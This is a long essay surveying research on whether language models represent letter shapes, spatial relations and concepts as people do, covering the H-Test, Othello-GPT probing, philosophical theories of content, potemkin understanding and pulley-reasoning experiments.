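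The items suggest that missing eyesight isn't the main reason for these failures. In the published prompt for the vowel task, the test item and one of the examples in group B both start with "Lion". In the "ly" task, the test item and three examples in group B all end with "long". A model could have sorted both items correctly by matching whole words, without knowing any letters. Models that were still at chance probably had trouble with the sorting exercise itself. Some of the examples would have made it harder, because the palindrome prompt puts "garage" in group A, and sentences with only an initial capital appear in both groups of the capital-letter task.

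Lee and Lim report perfect scores for people, but they tested four students, each of whom saw a different number of examples. The students had three minutes to name the rule in each of the ten tasks, and all four named every rule. The students didn't label any test items, so there is no human percentage to compare with the models' scores.

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus then did much better than the earlier models. Both had trained on images, but that may not be the reason they improved. Lee and Lim compared an openly available text model with a version that had also trained on images. The text model scored 30.7%, well below chance, and the other version scored only 54.9%. They attribute most of that improvement to better instruction-following, and they say they can't explain how GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus succeeded.

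### Tokens and scale

Online critics of the H-Test blamed tokenization for the models' failures. A model that receives "owl" as a single number can't read the letters from it, which would handicap any reader, sighted or not. The test's creators replied that tokenization might affect some of the tasks but couldn't easily explain failures on repeated words or final punctuation. GPT-4 had made one of its largest gains over GPT-3.5 on repeated words, from 50.5% to 98%. The reply is fair, but it counts against their own explanation too, because noticing that the same word comes twice in a row doesn't require sight or hearing either.

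The critics also suspected that most of the models were too small. In earlier tests of Google's PaLM, spelling accuracy rose from as low as 32% in the smallest version, with 8 billion parameters, to 89% in the largest, with 540 billion. The H-Test researchers replied that they had tested 15 models, and that if scale were the answer, other model families should have shown at least some improvement. A critic answered that performance can stay flat as models grow and then rise at a certain size. The critics also objected to the extra training, because learning that one pair of words rhymes doesn't help with the next pair. Companies rarely disclose the size of their models, so no one could settle the argument from the H-Test scores alone.

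Later work supports both objections. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, asked four models with about 7 billion parameters to spell out single tokens of at least five letters. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94% of them perfectly and Amber, the weakest, 59%. To find where the models store spelling, Hiraoka and Inui trained probes to predict each letter from the list of numbers that represents a token before the first layer. The probes usually predicted the first letter correctly in three of the models, but did worse with each later letter. The models reconstruct the rest of the spelling in their middle and upper layers, so a model can spell a word even though the spelling isn't fully present in its input.

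In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary models on tokens and others on bytes, the codes that computers use for individual characters, and compared them on a test of word manipulation called CUTE. The token models scored 70% at the smallest size and 81% at the largest, while the byte models scored over 99% at every size. The byte models also did more computation on each passage and used some additional training techniques, so the change of input may not account for the whole difference. But none of the models used sight or sound, so the result is very hard to reconcile with the idea that spelling tasks require senses.

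Current models also handle letter shapes much better than the generation tested on the H-Test. The best score higher than people on McCarty and Morales's imagined-letter task, although several openly available models still can't predict how text will read upside down. Most leading models now take images as well as text, so their success doesn't directly refute a claim about text-only training.

### Letter Geometry

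Lee and Lim set a second, harder task that comes much closer to folding an H. Letter Geometry has about 90 multiple-choice questions about turning, flipping, adding and subtracting letters, with four options each, so guessing should score 25%. Lee and Lim publish five of the questions:

- Z after a quarter turn clockwise looks like N.
- 3 after a half turn looks like E.
- u flipped from left to right is still u.
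- u with an upside-down u added below it looks like H.
- L with I taken away leaves one horizontal stroke, but the options are =, A, 0 and J.

The first four questions have reasonable answers among their options, if we overlook the curves of the 3 and the small tail that many typefaces give to u. The fifth has no correct option. One faulty question in five suggests that the full set may contain others, which would lower the score that even a perfect reasoner could reach.

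They describe most models as close to the baseline. Yet GPT-3.5, a text-only model, scored 44%, which is about 40 correct answers where guessing would give 22 or 23. Claude 1 scored 40%, and GPT-4o scored around 15 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had scored at chance on the H-Test, so that test was a poor guide to whether a model could reason about letter shapes. GPT-3.5's score on Letter Geometry is low by human standards, but it suggests that the model had learned something from text about what letters look like and how they change.

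### Geometry that people leave out

Magnan and Kozlowski argue that writing will always leave a gap, because people rarely record the basic geometry of everyday life. An author can write that a key jammed or that a beam cleared a doorway without giving any distances or angles, since readers fill them in. On this account, a text-only model lacks a sense of space, and pictures wouldn't necessarily supply it. Magnan and Kozlowski point out that people born blind develop accurate spatial intuitions through touch and movement.

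The researchers therefore gave Qwen3-1.7B a workspace, an external memory that holds the position, rotation, size and outline of each object in a scene. The model adds an object when the text introduces one, updates the object's numbers when it moves, and reads the final numbers to answer questions. It answered 71% of 300 new problems correctly. It scored 98% on problems about position but only 55% on those about contact and gaps between outlines. When the researchers replaced the objects' numbers with zeros, the overall score fell to 38%.

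The fall shows that the model relies on the workspace, but the design made this almost unavoidable, because the model couldn't access the original text when it answered. Magnan and Kozlowski don't report how the unmodified model does on the same questions, so the experiment can't show how large the gap was to begin with.

Another of their results suggests that text conveys quite a lot about shape. They trained the system to match 2,840 nouns with about 50 basic outlines, then tested it on 32 nouns left out of this training, such as "umbrella" and "croissant". It produced the right basic shape 74% of the time, compared with 98% for the nouns it had trained on. The system learned the outlines from the new training, but it must have learned that a croissant belongs with the curved things from the text the model had already read. Magnan and Kozlowski accept that word representations learned from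 text already contain some shape structure. The gap they describe is therefore narrower than complete ignorance of shape. A text-only model may know roughly what shape an object is but have no reliable way to track it as it moves and turns.

### Words rated for taste, touch and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested for this gap using ordinary words. They took about 4,442 English words, such as "flower" and "justice", that thousands of people had already rated in two surveys, and asked four models of the 2023 generation to rate them on the same scales. Seven scales, such as how pleasant something is or how easy it is to imagine, didn't refer to any particular sense or action. Six measured how much people experience something through each sense, including awareness of the inside of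 the body, and five covered actions with parts of the body such as the hands or the mouth.

People disagree somewhat on such ratings, so Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with individual people at least as well as those people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no sign that the model agreed less well.

| Model | Trained on images | General scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
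|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | no | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | no | 2 | 0 | 0 |

This is better evidence for a gap than the H-Test, because it covers far more words, has a proper human comparison and shows the same order in every model. Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales closely related to vision. How closely a scale was related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement, but only 26% for Gemini and PaLM.

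Training on images may not be the only reason, since GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways. On taste, GPT-3.5's agreement with people was 2.8 standard deviations below people's agreement with each other, a very large gap, while GPT-4's was almost level with it. Neither model had tasted anything, and images are unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because people's ratings of taste are almost unrelated to their ratings of vision.

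The ratings also measure something different from reasoning about shape. When Xu and colleagues first used the survey's wording, the models replied that they had no bodies, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. A model could accurately rate how much people use their hands with scissors and still be unable to work out what happens when the blades turn. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may have done worst on actions because people seldom describe movements in writing, or because such knowledge depends on having a body. More or better text could close the gap only if the first explanation is right.

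### What people learn without sight

People who have been blind from birth also learn what things look like without seeing them. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) compared what blind and sighted people know about how animals look. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, which summarises their results, the two groups were similar overall but differed in some details. Both judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged bears to be larger than cows. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports a similar pattern for gestures and spoken descriptions. Blind and sighted people shared a lot of knowledge, and the differences in fine detail were greatest for animals, which few people get to handle.

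Blind people can also reason about shapes. *Drawing as a tool for investigating the nature of imagery representations* cites research in which people born blind showed the same characteristic effects as sighted people when they mentally rotated or scanned shapes. Lee and Lim call the evidence on blind people's imagery "rather mixed", though one of the four studies they cite, by Aleman and colleagues (2001), is called *Visual imagery without visual experience*.

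This is strong evidence that reasoning about an H doesn't require sight. It doesn't show that text is enough, because a blind person can run a finger along a raised H, fold a sheet of paper and walk around a room, and a text-only model can do none of these. Magnan and Kozlowski can therefore use the same evidence to support their view.

Colour is a better test of what language alone can teach, because nobody can feel it. In a study by Connolly and colleagues, which *Haptic Compensation* also describes, most of the blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately. But they didn't use colour when they sorted the same foods into groups, even though it could have helped. Similarly, a text-only model could be able to report that the bar of the letter H is in the middle but unable to use that fact when it folds the letter.

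## The view that models have representations that do the same work

A model that correctly describes an H may have a hidden state that stands for the height of the bar and guides its answers about folding. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that models have many states of this kind, even when they learned from nothing but text. The argument that such states are functionally equivalent to ours has three steps:

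1. An internal state represents a thing if it carries information about that thing, causes behaviour that depends on this information, and is related to other states as the thing is related to other things.
2. Language models have such states.
3. Where these states support the inferences that people draw, they are functionally equivalent to human representations.

Two philosophical papers defend versions of the first two steps. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from existing theories and argue that models meet all of them. Besides meeting the three conditions in step 1, a state must take part in reasoning that resembles ordinary human reasoning, and it must result from a selection process. Yetman's four conditions include information and a causal role in behaviour, but not structure or selection. Neither paper argues for the third step, which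 depends on what a particular model can infer about a particular thing.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour.

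In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in lists of Othello moves such as F5, D6, C3. The model received no rules and no board, so each of the 60 possible moves was an arbitrary symbol. The games were sequences of random legal moves, so the model could learn which moves were legal but not which were good. At its best, 99.99% of its moves were legal.

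There are far too many possible games to memorise, but the researchers also tested for memorisation directly. Every game starts with one of four moves. They picked one of these and retrained the model without any games that started with it. The model still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on the full range of games. A person looking at the board can see that the four openings are equivalent, because swapping rows and columns turns D3 into C4, and a half turn of the board turns D3 into E6. The model couldn't get this from the symbols, because nothing about them shows that D3 and C4 are mirror images.

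The researchers then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the hidden states. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that if the hidden states contained only the list of moves, a complex enough probe could learn the rules and reconstruct a board that the model never represented.

Neel Nanda and colleagues made this explanation much less likely in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). According to Yetman, Li's team had succeeded only with a more complex probe, but Nanda's team found that a very simple one worked if it sorted squares into "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty. The model predicts moves for both players, so this code probably lets it apply the same rule on every turn. Nanda's team then changed the hidden states to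 switch a disc between "yours" and "mine", and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

The opening position shows what such a change should do. White has discs on D4 and E5, black has discs on D5 and E4, and black may play D3, C4, F5 or E6. If the disc on D4 turns black, D3 and C4 stop being legal because they no longer trap a white disc. F6 becomes legal because black can now trap the white disc on E5 diagonally between F6 and D4. We would have no reason to expect a model that relied only on familiar lists of moves to make exactly these changes, especially since this board can't occur in a real game. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Othello-GPT predicts legal moves even on boards that no real game could reach.

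In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the exercise with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen. All of them learned the layout of the board, and their learned features were very similar.

Othello-GPT has a state that carries information about the board and guides its moves, which is strong evidence for the second step. But it doesn't always rely on that state. Late in a game, when almost every empty square is a legal move, it often selects a move before it has computed the board. Other researchers found that it computes moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that the rules of Othello are much like a grammar, since they make some sequences acceptable and others not. A model could therefore learn the board without being able to represent physical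 things such as keys and doorways.

### Directions and colours

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested something closer to ordinary concepts in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They gave GPT-3, a text-only model, some worked examples and then asked it to say where a single 1 was in a grid of 0s. Goldstein and Levinstein report that it could also do this on grids of new sizes. It answered correctly about the south and west when the examples had covered only the north and east, which suggests that it had already learned from text how the four directions are related. It also adapted when the researchers rotated the grids so that the usual direction words no longer fitted.

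The colour experiment worked in a similar way. Computers store a colour as three numbers from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue, so orange is (255, 165, 0). The researchers gave the model 60 of these codes with their names, all from a limited part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers had paired names and codes at random.

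GPT-3 might have been trained on web pages containing many of these codes, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole set of colours. One rotation sends (r, g, b) to (255 − g, r, b). Red gets the code (255, 255, 0), which normally means yellow, and orange gets (90, 255, 0), normally a bright green. Each code is now wrong, but red and orange are still 165 units apart. The model scored 36% on the rotated colours, about the same as on the real ones.

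Neither score is high, although the marking was strict. In Yetman's example, "wine" counted as wrong if the expected answer was "dark red". The result is still better evidence than a match between two sets of distances, like the one between the letter codes and the table of H, U, I and T, because the model had to use the relations among colours to answer new questions. But the test covered only one kind of inference.

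### Whether stored answers would explain the results

Yetman argues from both experiments that models are not only look-up tables. A table of stored Othello games would have no entry for a game whose first move was not in the table, and a table of real colour codes would give wrong answers after the rotation.

Defenders of the look-up view can reply that the table might be approximate. Yetman describes a translation system that sorts English words by their pairs of neighbouring letters. It has learned that "kitten", with the pairs ki, it, tt, te and en, is *chaton* in French. Given the new word "kitty", it finds three of those pairs and correctly outputs *chaton*. Yetman argues that this system still relies on representation, because it compares new words with stored representations of their features.

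This is a good reply, but it also shows how little the word "representation" may mean. "Kitchen" contains the letter pairs ki, it and en, so it matches "kitten" just as well as "kitty" does, and the system could call a kitchen a *chaton*. The system represents spelling, which doesn't show that it represents anything about kittens. Yetman deliberately takes no position on whether language models represent the world or only features of text.

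Models can also begin by memorising and later learn something more general. Nanda and colleagues trained a small model on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. At first the model got every training example right and did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the data it did well on both. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, it had learned to place the numbers around a circle and add them there, and then discarded what it had memorised. People who picture a clock face do something similar, though the resemblance may exist only because modular arithmetic is circular.

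### Four theories of content

Suppose researchers find a hidden state that is active when a text mentions a symmetric letter. Philosophers disagree about what would make this state represent the symmetry of letters and not just some pattern in the text.

On simple causal theories, a state represents whatever causes it. A person's thoughts about cats result from meeting cats, while a model's states result from text about cats. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats caused that text, so a causal chain still connects cats to the model. They also prefer informational theories, which don't require a state to be caused by what it represents. For example, a falling barometer carries information about a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both, although neither causes the other. Williams (2025) objects in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content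 in Large Language Models?* that people often write about absent, past or imaginary things, so a word's appearance can be a poor guide to whether the thing is present.

These theories also have trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose the state for symmetric letters is active for H and A but also for N, which doesn't fold onto itself. If the state represents whatever activates it, it represents "symmetric letter or N" and can never be wrong, even though we would like to call its response to N an error. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that it affects any claim about what a model represents if the claim rests on correlation alone.

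Teleological theories solve the problem by appealing to function. A frog snaps at any small black thing that flies past, but the habit survived because such things were usually food, so a frog that catches a pellet has made a mistake. For a language model, training can fill the role of evolution because it keeps changes that improve performance. If training favoured our state because the state picked out symmetric letters, then its response to N is an error.

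It is hard to say what training favoured. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków while most people go on writing "Warsaw". A model trained only to predict text succeeds if it answers "Warsaw", even though the answer is now false. By the same standard, if most writers were wrong about folding an H, a model that repeated their mistake would also succeed. Many models also have a later stage of training, in which people rate answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Williams thinks this stage does favour true answers, so it gives the model a task that concerns the world. Goldstein and Levinstein think even the first stage could favour representing the world, because understanding physics helps to predict the words of a physics textbook.

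Structural theories compare a representation to a map, whose marks are arranged like the places they stand for. Models have plenty of this kind of structure. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that they could work out the positions of cities and the dates of events from the hidden states of Llama-2 models. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found a modest match between how three text-only models arrange colour words and how people perceive colours.

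But a match can occur by accident. In Williams's example, distances between states in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. The frog doesn't represent the asteroids, because the match does nothing to help it survive. Williams therefore also requires that the relations between the internal states affect later processing, and that the system succeed because those relations match the ones in the world.

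An experiment by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick gives some support for the first. They found that a model answered "Warsaw" to a question about the capital of Poland by adding a list of numbers to its hidden state. Adding the same list to a state that was about to produce "China" changed the answer to "Beijing". So the model's processing seems to depend on a relation between countries and capitals that many of its states share. But the method had no effect in 37% of cases.

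The fourth theory is the conceptual-role account. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use it to argue that models probably capture important parts of meaning. They conclude that we can tell whether a model grasps meanings only from how its internal states are related, not from its design, training data or training task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a further point in their favour, which is that we have concepts of justice, prime numbers and quarks although nobody has seen or touched any of them.

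Unlike justice, the letter H has a shape that people can see and touch. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even a theory based on inference needs some interaction with the world, such as pointing to an animal and saying "this is a cat". This objection has less force against inferences about folding, because they all follow from a verbal description of the H.

### Where the theories disagree

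The theories disagree most clearly about a case that the philosopher Donald Davidson invented, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact physical copy of a living person. In a similar case for a language model, a faulty machine fills a disk with random numbers that happen to be exactly those of a trained model. The copy would answer every question about the letter H just as the original does.

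On a conceptual-role theory such as Piantadosi and Hill's, the copy's states have the same content as the original's, because they are connected in the same way. On the classical teleological theory they have no content, because nothing selected them. On a simple causal theory, no causal chain connects real letters to what the copy seems to know about them. A structural theorist would find the same internal map in both, but might deny that the copy's map has a function. Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's more flexible teleological theory, which would let the copy's states gain content once it began to learn from feedback.

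The copy and the original are functionally equivalent, whatever their histories, because they support the same inferences equally easily. Someone who holds a strict theory of content can therefore deny that a model's states are about the letter H and still accept that they are functionally equivalent to ours. Conversely, a state might count as being about the H because training selected it for that purpose, yet support only one or two of the inferences that people can draw.

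*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that words have meaning only if whoever produces them has the right kind of intentions, and that models can't plausibly have these. Like Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, this doesn't affect the argument about equivalence.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, accepts that models compress the patterns in their data but thinks that the main theories of the mind are about richer states, which a system uses according to what they are about. Such a state must also be able to misrepresent, and the mistake must count as a failure for the system itself, not only for an observer. Yetman doesn't require this last condition, arguing that success and failure depend on how a system uses its representations as well as on their accuracy. A map of Toronto that is accurate only about the highways will serve a driver who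 stays on them as well as a perfect map would.

### Text or the world

Even if models use structured states, those states might reflect text rather than the world. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because people write about similar colours in similar ways. A model that had learned only how people write about colours would still arrange colour words in a way that resembled a map of colours.

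Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish representations of the world from representations of text. Researchers would look for cases where the two differ. For example, writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Researchers could then adjust a model's hidden states to match either the true capitals or the most common pairings, and see which change improved its performance more. They would measure performance by the accuracy of predictions for a model trained only to predict text, and by the truthfulness of answers for one also trained on people's ratings.

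In the nearest existing experiment, Yida Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the hidden states of two models that had read a city's name. Moving the states away from the city's true latitude and longitude made the models much worse at naming its country. Moving them closer to the true position helped only a little. This suggests the models use something like a map, but as Williams notes, the researchers didn't test whether a structure based only on word patterns would have mattered just as much.

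Goldstein and Levinstein reply more generally that a capable enough reader can form hypotheses about whatever produced the text, as scientists do about particles they can't see. They cite experiments by Adam Shai and colleagues, who generated sequences of symbols from a process with hidden states. Models trained only on the symbols developed internal states that represented how likely each hidden state was. This shows that models can infer a hidden source from its output, though an artificial process is much simpler than the world people write about.

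Another reply concerns reference, the link between a word and the thing it names. Most of us have had no contact with the mathematician Peano, but we can refer to him because we belong to a community that uses his name. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that models could come to refer to things in much the same way. This may explain how a model's "H" refers to the letter, but not how the model could fold one. Someone who has heard only the name of a Georgian letter can refer to it without knowing its shape.

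Researchers could fairly easily separate what a model knows about a letter's shape from what it has read about that letter by inventing new letters. They might describe a letter with two uprights and two bars, one joining the tops and the other joining the midpoints, and ask whether it folds onto itself. It does from left to right but not from top to bottom. Because the letter is new, a model can't rely on what people usually write about it, so a correct answer would have to come from the description and what the model has learned about shapes in general. People can answer from the description too, so it matters little for this inference whether we say the model represents a shape in the world or the consequences of a description.

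### Similar structure and similar use

Models seem to represent things in increasingly similar ways as they become larger and more capable. Minyoung Huh and colleagues found this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) by comparing which inputs each model represents as similar. The trend held even between models trained on text and models trained on images. Huh and colleagues suggested that the models are converging on the structure of a single reality.

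Landau and Keren reject this inference because two models may arrange their inputs in the same way without anything determining what either arrangement represents. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who showed that larger models have more chances to match by accident. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the matches disappeared, although some agreement in local, task-relevant structure remained. Even perfect matches wouldn't show that models resemble people, because these comparisons are between models.

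A structural match with people also wouldn't show that a model uses its representations as people do. Yetman points out that a driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost. A driver who holds it correctly has a map with the same structure but makes different turns. In the same way, a model could arrange letters by similarity as people do and then apply the wrong operation when asked to fold one.

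Sam Musker and Ellie Pavlick looked at use directly in 2023. They gave GPT-4 short stories about objects such as mops and pencils, taken from an earlier experiment on people, and asked whether each object counted as, for example, a mop. In some stories the object had the wrong physical structure, or someone used it in the wrong way. In others, its maker had intended it for something else, or its user had a different goal. As with people, each of these changes made GPT-4 less likely to answer yes, and the object's structure and handling mattered more than anyone's purposes. GPT-4's inferences therefore depended on the facts in a similar way to people's, which is the kind of similarity that functional equivalence requires. Musker and Pavlick did not conclude that GPT-4 has an internal causal model of mops, because they had looked only at its answers.

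Other researchers have looked inside larger models. Yetman describes how a team at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the team raised it to ten times its original value, the model brought up the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and even described itself as the bridge. So the feature affects what the model says, but this doesn't show that the model can work out what would happen if a cable broke.

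Research on Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 came closer to showing inference. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the researchers traced how the model answers some questions by combining facts it stores separately. The researchers also found that the same internal features respond to a concept in English, French and Chinese, and that the model processes each language separately only at the end. A representation that works in several languages and combines with other facts is much more like a human concept than a list of phrases would be. None of these experiments tested whether a model can change a shape and draw conclusions from the result.

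### Representations without settled goals

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models represent the world, but they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires. On most theories, a representation counts as a belief only if it works together with desires to produce actions, so a system with beliefs needs fairly stable dispositions to act.

They find evidence on both sides. AI agents can break a programming task into parts, write and test the code, and change their plans when something fails, and it seems natural to explain this by what the agent believes and wants. But the goals come from the user's instructions, and agents may start each session with no memory of earlier ones. They think the most serious problem is that a small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's behaviour. One possible answer is that each conversation involves a different agent with its own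 goals. Another is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces all the different behaviour.

A system doesn't need desires to work out how a letter folds, but its internal state does need to be somewhat stable across different wordings of the question. If a model judges the letter H correctly when the question mentions folding but incorrectly when it mentions a mirror, its state supports the inference only under some wordings. Most people would treat the two questions as the same once they had the shape in mind. So a comparison with people has to vary the wording as well as the letters, and count how often the answer for each letter stays the same across wordings.

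## The view that models reach similar answers by different representations

Someone who can explain what a haiku is can normally also recognise one and fill in a missing word, because these abilities draw on the same knowledge. Some researchers think that language models have representations but organise them differently, so a model that answers one question correctly may fail related questions that a person would get right. On an exam, such a model could give the same answers as people by different steps, which would make it weakly but not strongly equivalent to them.

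The difference could be in format, as McCarty and Morales suspect, or in how representations of the same format are connected. A model might store "H has two uprights and a bar" and "H looks the same upside down" as unrelated facts. It could then learn either one without the other, even if its training text contained everything needed to link them.

### What an exam assumes

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, begin by asking why exams work. The concept of a haiku applies to countless poems, but an exam can include only a few questions about it. We trust the result because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will define it wrongly and make the same error in every haiku they write, so one good question is enough to reveal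 the mistake.

Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that takes any proposed definition or example and returns 1 if the interpretation counts it as valid and 0 otherwise. Let *f\** be the correct interpretation and *F*ₕ the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that any interpretation in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f\** on those questions agrees with it everywhere. For the concept of a haiku, asking for a definition might be a keystone.

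Language models have their own set of possible interpretations, *F*ₗ. If it is the same as *F*ₕ, a keystone works for models too. But *F*ₗ might include an interpretation that is right on the keystone and wrong elsewhere, and a model with that interpretation would pass the exam without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, facades built to look like real settlements. Lee and Lim's transcript about the letter H has the same pattern, since most people who can describe the letter correctly can also work out how it folds.

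### From defining a haiku to writing one

To measure how common this is, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model defined each concept and then had to use it in three ways. For a haiku, the four tasks work like this:

- **Definition.** The model has to give the three lines and their 5, 7 and 5 syllables.
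- **Classification.** The model reads a poem and answers whether it is a haiku. "Folding the letter / along its middle crossbar / ink lands upon ink" has the right syllable count. Without "middle" it doesn't, because the second line has only five syllables.
- **Generation.** The model writes a haiku that meets extra conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". That word takes three syllables, which leaves two or four for the rest of its line.
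- **Editing.** The model receives a haiku with a part missing and supplies words that complete it, or words that stop it from being a haiku.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how they did on the other tasks after a correct definition. Guessing gets 50% of classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate for that task so that a potemkin rate of 1 means performance no better than guessing.

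| Task | Potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when it had to use the scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and when asked about them, it said they didn't rhyme. It is hard to think of a single misunderstanding of rhyme that would lead a person to do all three.

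The averages obscure large differences between tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it generated or edited examples of psychological biases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash failed all nine of its generation tasks in game theory. Some of those tasks were difficult. One required a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. A person who understood that concept could still get the table wrong. About 80% of the edits were also in game theory, so the editing score is weak evidence about haikus. For biases, the models classified Reddit posts that three psychologists had labelled by majority vote, and some of the "errors" may be cases on which experts disagree.

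A more serious problem is that no group of people took the test. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think people wouldn't make, and many readers will agree with them. But their argument depends on how well people who can define a concept actually do on the other tasks.

### Models that disagree with themselves

A person who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables would consistently accept their own faulty poems as haikus. To test models for this kind of consistency, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models produce examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate conversation to classify what it had written. GPT-4o's classifications contradicted its earlier answers 32% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did so about 30% of the time. These inconsistencies are better evidence than the error rates that models organise concepts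 differently from people, because measuring them doesn't depend on anyone else's idea of the right answer.

The two most consistent models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, contradicted their own answers only about 2% of the time. Both write reasoning tokens before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 still got 52% of the edits wrong, tied for the worst result of the seven models, so a model can interpret a concept consistently and still fail to apply it.

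In another test, models wrote new questions related to exam questions they had answered correctly, answered the new questions, and graded their own answers. Claude, for example, wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, then rejected that answer when grading it. Across all models, the grades were wrong about 31% of the time by this standard, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers treat the resulting score as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a grader can also overlook mistakes. But it may not be a reliable lower bound, because they told the grader to accept an answer only if its reasoning was completely correct, so a model could reject a right answer because of a clumsy explanation.

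*3DCodeEdit* (2026) tested 44 models on following instructions to change programs that build three-dimensional shapes. Among the weakest models, 82% of failures came from misreading the instruction or the program, or from writing code that didn't run. Stronger models made these mistakes less often, and when they failed, their code more often ran and changed the intended parts but built the wrong shape. This suggests that models in 2026 still have a gap between following an instruction and foreseeing its result, although these figures are shares of failures, not failure rates. The gap could also come from weak spatial reasoning in general, without any unusual organisation of concepts.

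### Right answers about pulleys, with the wrong reasons

A model's explanation can also fail to match its answer. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, studied this with pulley systems, which psychologists have long used to study how people reason about machines. A system's mechanical advantage is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. A single pulley fixed to the ceiling has an advantage of 1 because it only changes the direction of the pull, while a single pulley attached to the weight has an advantage of 2 because two stretches of rope share the load. Both systems have one pulley, so counting pulleys can't distinguish them.

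The models received each diagram as drawing code, not as an image. In the first experiment, four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, estimated the mechanical advantage of 810 pulley systems, with true values from 1 to 5. They were right between 23% and 26% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Their estimates rose mainly with the number of pulleys and hardly changed with rope thickness or ceiling height. Relying on the number of pulleys is crude but not foolish, because systems with more pulleys usually have a greater advantage.

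The second experiment paired each of 30 working systems with the same parts placed at random. Asked which had the greater advantage, the models chose the working system 81% of the time on average, but their explanations didn't mention that only one system was connected. According to the conference abstract, Robertson and Wolff's *LLMs have "mental" models* (2025), the models tended to assume that both were connected and to argue from false premises. GPT-4, for instance, chose correctly but explained that the system had more pulleys and a longer path for the rope. Both systems had three pulleys, and rope length makes no difference in an ideal system.

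A person who chose the working system because the other was just loose parts would almost certainly say so. Robertson and Wolff suggest that the models had some internal representation of the layout that influenced their answers but not their explanations. The wording of the question may partly explain why the models didn't mention the loose parts, because it described both diagrams as pulley systems, with instructions to treat both as ideal. A model that took this literally would have had to invent some other reason for its choice.

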